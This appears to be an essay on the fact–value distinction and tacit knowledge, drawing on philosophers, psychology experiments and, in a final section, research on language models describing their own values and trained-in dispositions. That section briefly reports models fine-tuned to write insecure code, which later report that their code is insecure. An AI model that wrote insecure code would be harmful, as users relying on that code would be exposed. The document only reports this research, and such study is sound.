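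Millgram's reply to *Virtue and Reason* challenges the premise that the parts of a divided concept must recombine deductively. McDowell assumes that if a virtuous person's perception divides into facts and a rule for action, the two together must guarantee the right action. No rule can do that, so he concludes that the perception does not divide. Millgram uses the concept of a winner as an example. A judge sees that a runner came first, applies the rule "give the winner the prize", and awards it to her. If the mafia has decided that someone else is to win, a prudent judge might not follow the rule. But knowing who won never guaranteed what the judge would do, so the divided concept need only give the same incomplete guidance as the original.

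McDowell needs a stronger guarantee because he holds that a virtue leads only to right conduct. Millgram points out that we have no reason to think anyone has ever mastered a concept that makes them infallible. The thick concepts people actually use are more like "winner", since someone can correctly see that a remark would be tactful and still decide that the truth matters more.

Millgram also warns against relying on the failure to define thick concepts. People rarely introduce or learn words through definitions, and they need a new word mainly when existing words are inadequate. We should therefore expect most concepts, evaluative or not, to resist definition.

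### Skills without rules and skills without parts

Whether a skill can be codified is a different question from whether it divides into fact and value. A birdwatcher may be able to tell two kinds of warbler apart at a glance but be unable, even in principle, to write down how she does it. Her skill resists rules, yet it contains no evaluation of warblers. Conversely, a hen that calls her chicks to food follows a simple rule, but her call both reports food and summons the chicks, and the chicks cannot use the report without the summons.

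McDowell argues that a virtuous person's perception does not divide into a description and an evaluation, and one of his premises is that no rule codifies what she perceives. Elstein and Hurka show that this premise cannot be enough, because if no rule captures what is good, then no rule will capture any concept that combines a description with "good", even though that concept has two distinct parts. A defender of McDowell would need a different kind of evidence, such as a person whose grasp of which acts are cruel always changed along with how much she minded them.

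The dinner guest's tact seems to divide partly into tacit knowledge and tacit values. She can tell that the question about work will hurt the host. A spiteful guest could use the same ability to ask it, though neither of them could write a manual for it. The tactful guest also judges when sparing someone's feelings would become dishonest, as it might if the host were asking a friend to invest in the failed business. The spiteful guest could learn to imitate this judgement to seem tactful. To do it well in new situations, he would have to understand what she cares about, but he would not have to care about it himself.

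## What happens when tacit knowledge and values are put into words

An apprentice asks a cook how thick a butter sauce should be. The cook, who has never put this into words before, answers, "It should coat the back of a spoon." Her answer may accurately describe a standard she has applied for years. She may instead have come up with the standard on the spot, and may now start rejecting sauces she would have served last week. Or her answer may be false because she actually judges thickness by the drag on the whisk.

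If a person's words report something she already had, any division between her knowledge and her values was there before she spoke. If her words create that division, the fact–value distinction might fit what she says but not the tacit state behind it.

### Prizing and appraising

In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), the pragmatist philosopher John Dewey wrote that valuing something means primarily prizing it, or holding it dear, and only secondarily appraising it, or judging how much it is worth beside other things. Someone who keeps her grandmother's ring and would be miserable to lose it prizes the ring, while a jeweller who compares its worth with that of other rings appraises it.

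Prizing comes first and needs no words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains that Dewey said an infant is valuing when it turns towards a voice or spits out bitter food, though it has no idea of what it values. He also counted habits, such as picking up food with a fork without thinking about it. This use of the word is so broad that it implies an overtrained rat values pressing its lever even when the food disgusts it.

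A child who jumps up and down and shouts "Goody!" at an ice cream cone is expressing her liking. If she says "I like ice cream", she is reporting a fact about herself. Dewey counted neither as a value judgment. He thought people make value judgments when they ask whether to go on liking or seeking something, usually because something has gone wrong. Suppose a woman gets a stomach ache whenever she eats ice cream and works out that lactose is the cause. She imagines giving up ice cream, taking pills or buying a lactose-free kind. The pills would be a bother and the lactose-free kind tastes just as good, so she judges the lactose-free kind best. She now wants lactose-free ice cream, which she didn't want before, and she knows why.

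On this account, a report describes how the speaker already values something, while an appraisal is a new act of valuing. The cook's remark about the spoon could be either. Her past sauces could prove her wrong if she is telling the apprentice what she has always liked, but not if she is deciding for the first time what sort of sauce is worth the trouble.

Dewey held that experience can test value judgments, because they predict that someone who acts in a certain way will value the result. The woman can buy the lactose-free ice cream and see whether it satisfies her. But this tests only a prediction about what she will value. A man who takes up gambling may love it, as he predicted, while his family denies that he ought to gamble. Dewey would tell him to consider the wider consequences, such as the unpaid rent, but these count against gambling only if somebody minds them. Dewey would not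 have seen this as a defect, because he did not think value judgments could be judged by anything outside human conduct. Someone who accepts the inferential form of the fact–value distinction will still want to know what justifies the step from "he will value it" to "he ought to do it".

### Saying what one already does

On Robert Brandom's account, putting things into words looks more like reporting. Brandom (1998), in *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, begins with the word "if". People can infer from "it is raining" that the streets will be wet, and accept the same inference from others, without having a word for "if". Once they have the word, they can say "If it is raining, the streets will be wet", which states as a claim the inference they previously only made in practice. Brandom denies that the inference lacked a premise before then, a position that fits the lesson of Ryle's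 regress.

"Ought", "prefer" and similar words have the same function for reasoning that ends in action. Suppose a woman reasons that only her umbrella will keep her dry, and so opens it. Many philosophers would say that she relies on an unstated premise, that she wants to stay dry, since the reasoning would fail if she wanted to dance in the rain. Brandom replies that nearly all everyday reasoning has exceptions. A dry match will light if someone strikes it, but not in a room without oxygen. Nobody can list every such exception, so he thinks it is a mistake to treat the absence of each one as a hidden premise.

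Her preference shows in a pattern of reasoning. She would also accept reasoning that led her to stand under an awning or stay in the car, and "I prefer to stay dry" states what she endorses in all these cases. Other patterns correspond to other kinds of "ought". A bank employee has a reason to wear a necktie to work whatever she wants, but only because of her job. If repeating some gossip would hurt someone to no purpose, Brandom takes that to be a reason for anyone not to repeat it.

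The same approach could clarify why the cook throws out grainy sauce, even if she has never used the word "ought" about sauce. She has a preference if she would do this only with sauce she meant to eat herself, and she is following a house rule if she expects it of everyone in her kitchen but not of cooks elsewhere. On Brandom's view, the vocabulary of fact and value expresses a difference that exists in practice between inferences that lead to claims and inferences that lead to actions. The same premise can serve in both kinds of inference. For example, "it is raining" can support the conclusion that the streets will be wet and the decision to take an umbrella.

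Brandom's account of making things explicit helps most with people who already make claims. He holds that giving a reason for an action always means expressing a judgment, so the reasoner needs a belief to use as a premise. A cook's belief that the sauce is grainy can be such a premise. But when she moves the pan in response to a cue she cannot name, she has no obvious premise, so there is little to make explicit.

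Brandom also explains "ought" through what people commit themselves to and what they are entitled to. *Making 'Reasons' Explicit* asks how commitment and entitlement relate to "ought" and "reason", and what makes them normative. If they are already normative, Brandom has explained what "ought" is for without deriving it from facts about how people behave.

Stated norms can also differ from the ones people act on. Brandom treats "I should" as attributing a commitment to oneself, and "I shall" as acknowledging it in the way that normally leads to action. In weakness of will, someone says "I should" but not "I shall". So even if a word like "ought" is suited to expressing what people already accept in practice, a particular person may use it to express a norm they don't accept in practice.

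### Treating unstated ideas as fallible

The physicist David Deutsch calls knowledge that is not in words "inexplicit", a term discussed in Reason Is Fun's *Physics of Inexplicit Ideas* (2023). In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch gives grammar as an example. Another example is an exercise book with instructions to do a certain number of repetitions and ignore the discomfort. The reader's reluctance to go on may contain knowledge that the book's explicit theory lacks, though either could be wrong. Deutsch says of explicit, inexplicit, conscious and unconscious ideas, "They all contain truth, and they all contain error", and thinks it is always a mistake to shield one kind from criticism by the others.

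People can criticize an idea without being able to state it. The reader can try fewer repetitions or a different exercise and see whether her reluctance disappears. If she then says "I was afraid for my knee", she is guessing about her reluctance, and later experience may refute the guess. On this view, putting a tacit idea into words produces a new idea that may or may not describe the old one correctly. She can also learn from her reluctance without classifying it. It might be a forecast of injury or a dislike of boredom, and either would be a reason to look for a better routine.

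Deutsch (2002) nevertheless keeps part of the fact–value distinction. In *How are moral assertions connected with the world of facts?*, he accepts that factual and moral assertions cannot be deduced from each other, but argues that factual and moral *explanations* are connected. For example, tens of millions of people believed that the Israeli secret service carried out the September 11 attacks, a factual mistake that Deutsch thinks bears the imprint of moral wrongness. Creationists' difficulty in understanding evolution is another example. In the opposite direction, Galileo's search for factual truth forced him to question the Church's moral authority. Deutsch proposes the general principle that right values are connected with true factual theories, and wrong values with false ones.

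These examples support the weaker claim that what people value affects which facts they are willing to see. A historian can explain the conspiracy theory by its believers' hatred without assuming that the hatred is wrong. Wicked projects often require true theories too. A poisoner, for example, needs true beliefs about which substances kill. The weaker claim still matters for tacit states. Someone who distrusts a neighbour without being able to say why may have a false belief and a hostile attitude that sustain each other. Criticism of either could then weaken both, even though neither follows logically from the other.

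### Principles that people follow but cannot state

How well people describe what guides them is an empirical question. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) first established which principles people's moral judgments followed, then asked the same people to explain those judgments.

On a website, 332 people rated characters' actions in stories on a scale from 1 ("forbidden") through 4 ("permissible") to 7 ("obligatory"). In one story, Frank pushes a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway boxcar, which slows it and saves five people. Evan achieves the same result by pulling a lever that drops the man, without touching him. Jeff fails to pull a lever that would stop the man from falling. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto another track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it. Each of the other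 three cases differs from Evan's by one factor.

The experiment had 18 such pairs, and in 17 of them the average ratings differed significantly in the expected direction. People judged harmful actions worse than harmful omissions, harm through physical contact worse than harm without it, and harm intended as a means worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. Participants then saw up to five pairs in which their own ratings had followed one of these principles, and explained the difference. The researchers classified 526 explanations:

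| Principle behind the ratings | Gave a difference that could account for them | Expressed uncertainty | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is worse than omission | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Contact is worse than no contact | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Intended harm is worse than a side effect | 32% | 22% | 17% |

Some people who could not explain their ratings said they had clicked the wrong button or assumed facts that the story ruled out. Other people identified the principle behind their ratings but disavowed it. One participant wrote, "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive". Putting the tacit standard into words led this participant directly to what Dewey called appraisal, and they gave up the standard.

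Someone who gives a good explanation may not have had the principle in mind all along, because she could have worked it out by comparing the two stories. Cushman and colleagues therefore regard their method as better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it. Failures to explain are more informative, but some may come from people whose two ratings differed by chance and who had no principle to state. For five of the six pairs about intention, the average difference was only 0.24 to 0.50 points. The gap between the principles remained when the researchers adjusted for the size of these differences, but with only 18 pairs the adjustment is rough.

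Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, studied the principle about intended harm with a larger set of responses, also collected online. The research group was largely the same, so this was not an independent replication. In 2018, the Many Labs 2 project, in which teams around the world repeated published experiments, reproduced the differences in judgment from the 2007 study but did not test whether people could explain them.

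The part that people cannot state may be how they see what happened, rather than a value. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between action and omission, and between means and side effects, also affect how people represent events in non-moral terms, and that these representations appear to explain the effect on moral judgment. Someone might therefore hold the explicit value that it is worse to kill on purpose, yet have no idea why Evan's lever seems more like killing on purpose than Dennis's does.

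### Giving reasons for liking a jam

Putting a preference into words can also change it. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had already rated. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts', compared with 0.55 for students who did not analyse their reasons. In a second experiment, on 243 students' preferences for college courses, analysing reasons again moved people away from expert opinion, and so did evaluating every attribute of every course.

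The proposed explanation is that people do not know all the reasons why they like something, so they list whatever is easy to put into words. Because lumpiness is easy to describe, a student may write that a jam is lumpy, conclude from her own description that she must not like it much, and lower her rating.

However, agreement with experts is a questionable measure of success. A reader of *Thinking Too Much* pointed out that if the experts had judged the jams without introspection, students who introspected would unsurprisingly disagree with them. A student who likes a cheap jam also isn't mistaken about her own taste. A later experiment by Wilson, Schooler and others avoided this problem by measuring students' satisfaction with their own choices. Students who thought about their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it three weeks later. Thinking about reasons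 had apparently changed their choice without permanently changing their taste.

Analysing reasons can also make factual judgments worse. In a 1999 study by Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine, basketball enthusiasts who analysed their reasons before predicting the results of tournament games picked fewer winners than those who did not. The experimenters could check these predictions against the scores, without having to treat anyone's taste as the standard.

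The jam experiment was small, and a direct replication by another laboratory is hard to find. In a related experiment from 1990, Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler found that people who described a bank robber's face were worse at picking him out of a line-up. Alogna et al. (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated this experiment in many laboratories. Describing the face reduced correct identifications by about 16 percentage points when people did it just before the line-up, but by only about 4 points when they did it 20 minutes earlier. Putting knowledge into words can thus interfere with using it, at least for a while, even when the knowledge is purely factual, such as what a man looks like.

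This doesn't mean that putting a judgment into words always does harm. People seem most vulnerable when they know little about what they are judging. Dewey's connoisseur, who knows from trying many jams which features she likes, has better reasons to give than a student who has to invent some on the spot.

### Learning about one's own values

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study how minds represent things, proposed in 2024 that people learn about their values from evidence, as they learn about anything else. For example, someone who says "I thought I wanted that, but then I tried it and it was disappointing" is correcting a belief about what they value. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the evidence is reward, meaning brain signals such as those that accompany enjoyment and disgust.

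In one example, someone tries the Mexican dish escamoles, enjoys it, and concludes that it is good. Then he hears that it is made of ant larvae, feels disgusted, and thinks less of it. Next he learns that it is healthy, and since he already believes that he values health, he raises his estimate again without any new feeling. Finally, he reflects that he has an automatic aversion to putting insects in his mouth, so his disgust is weak evidence of what he values.

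The last step is standard reasoning about evidence. Suppose he is initially 50% confident that he values escamoles, and thinks he would have a 90% chance of feeling disgust if he does not value them and a 10% chance if he does. Feeling disgust then reduces his confidence to 10%. If he learns that his aversion to insects would have produced the disgust in either case, the disgust is no longer evidence, and his confidence returns to 50%.

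The cook's statement that "it should coat the back of a spoon" would then be a hypothesis about her own standard. Her satisfaction or irritation with the next few sauces would help test it.

Wentworth and Lorell present their proposal as explaining how evidence can cross from "is" to "ought". But what someone values is a fact about him, so the steps in the example go from one fact to another. To conclude that he ought to eat the food in the example, he also needs the premise that he ought to pursue what he values. The proposal helps explain how people could discover their own tacit values, but it leaves intact the claim that no "ought" follows from facts alone.

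An evaluation might still enter when he decides which feelings count as evidence. The follow-up essay *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* tries to make this a factual matter too. It compares values to an object that exists only on a television screen. Viewers can still discover a scratch on the object, because treating the pictures as views of one thing is the most compact way to describe them. Likewise, a person's values are the consistent set of valuations that best summarizes the rewards her brain receives. Her values change if ageing or pregnancy gives her lastingly different rewards, but only her beliefs about her values change if she discovers that she would always have hated to gain power by trampling on others. The essay treats a drug rush like a fault in the television, so the rush is not evidence of what she values.

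One commenter objected that some people call a drug awesome rather than saying it has hijacked their reward system. For someone who has enjoyed a drug for years, the most compact summary might well include valuing it. Anyone who insists that he does not really value it needs a standard other than compactness, and calling the rush a fault then looks more like a value judgment than a factual discovery.

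Another comment concerned rats that dislike salt until they are short of it, and then like it. One could say that their values change, or that they always value keeping their bodies in balance. The reply was to choose whichever description better summarizes their rewards. The choice may therefore depend on how much of a rat's life the summary has to cover.

Felt reward may also miss some values. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024) that explicit representations of value in the mind do not capture all of an agent's values, because some lie in how the agent divides up the possibilities. A scrupulous shop assistant may never see stealing from the till as a possibility, so she never feels the pang of disgust that could teach her that she values honesty.

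### Comparing what language models do with what they state

Researchers can observe a great deal of a language model's behaviour and also ask the model about it. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied Claude, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's response required interpretation instead of resting mainly on facts. They had Claude label the values that its responses stated or implied. It found 3,307 values, most commonly helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Human reviewers agreed that the labels represented the conversations accurately 98.8% of the time.

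The method infers values from patterns in the responses, so it has the usual difficulty of distinguishing a value from a habit. A model trained to give long answers might be labelled with "thoroughness" whether or not anything in it favours being thorough. It is more informative that the model often stated ethical and epistemic values explicitly when it resisted a request, though strong resistance occurred in only 3.0% of conversations. Dewey thought that people turn from prizing to appraising when something blocks their usual course of action, and the model's explicit statements of values follow a similar pattern.

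Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me about Yourself*, tested whether models can describe dispositions that nobody has described to them. They trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two options, without labelling it as risky. Models trained on risky choices tended to describe themselves as bold when asked about their attitude to risk. Models trained to write insecure code could also report that their code was insecure. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) made the test more precise in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained models to choose between things such as apartments using randomly assigned weights for features like natural light and quiet. The models could report these weights fairly accurately, and became more accurate with practice.

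However, a model can describe its disposition accurately without examining it. Atticus Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-of-Context Reasoning*, found that in several cases of this kind, training had mostly added one constant pattern to the model's internal activity. The same pattern could make a model choose gambles and make it choose the word "bold", much as nervousness can make a person's voice shake and also lead her to say, truthfully, that she is nervous, even if she hasn't noticed her voice. The models' statements are also factual reports about what they tend to do, so a model that correctly reports that its code is insecure has not said whether insecure code is worth writing.
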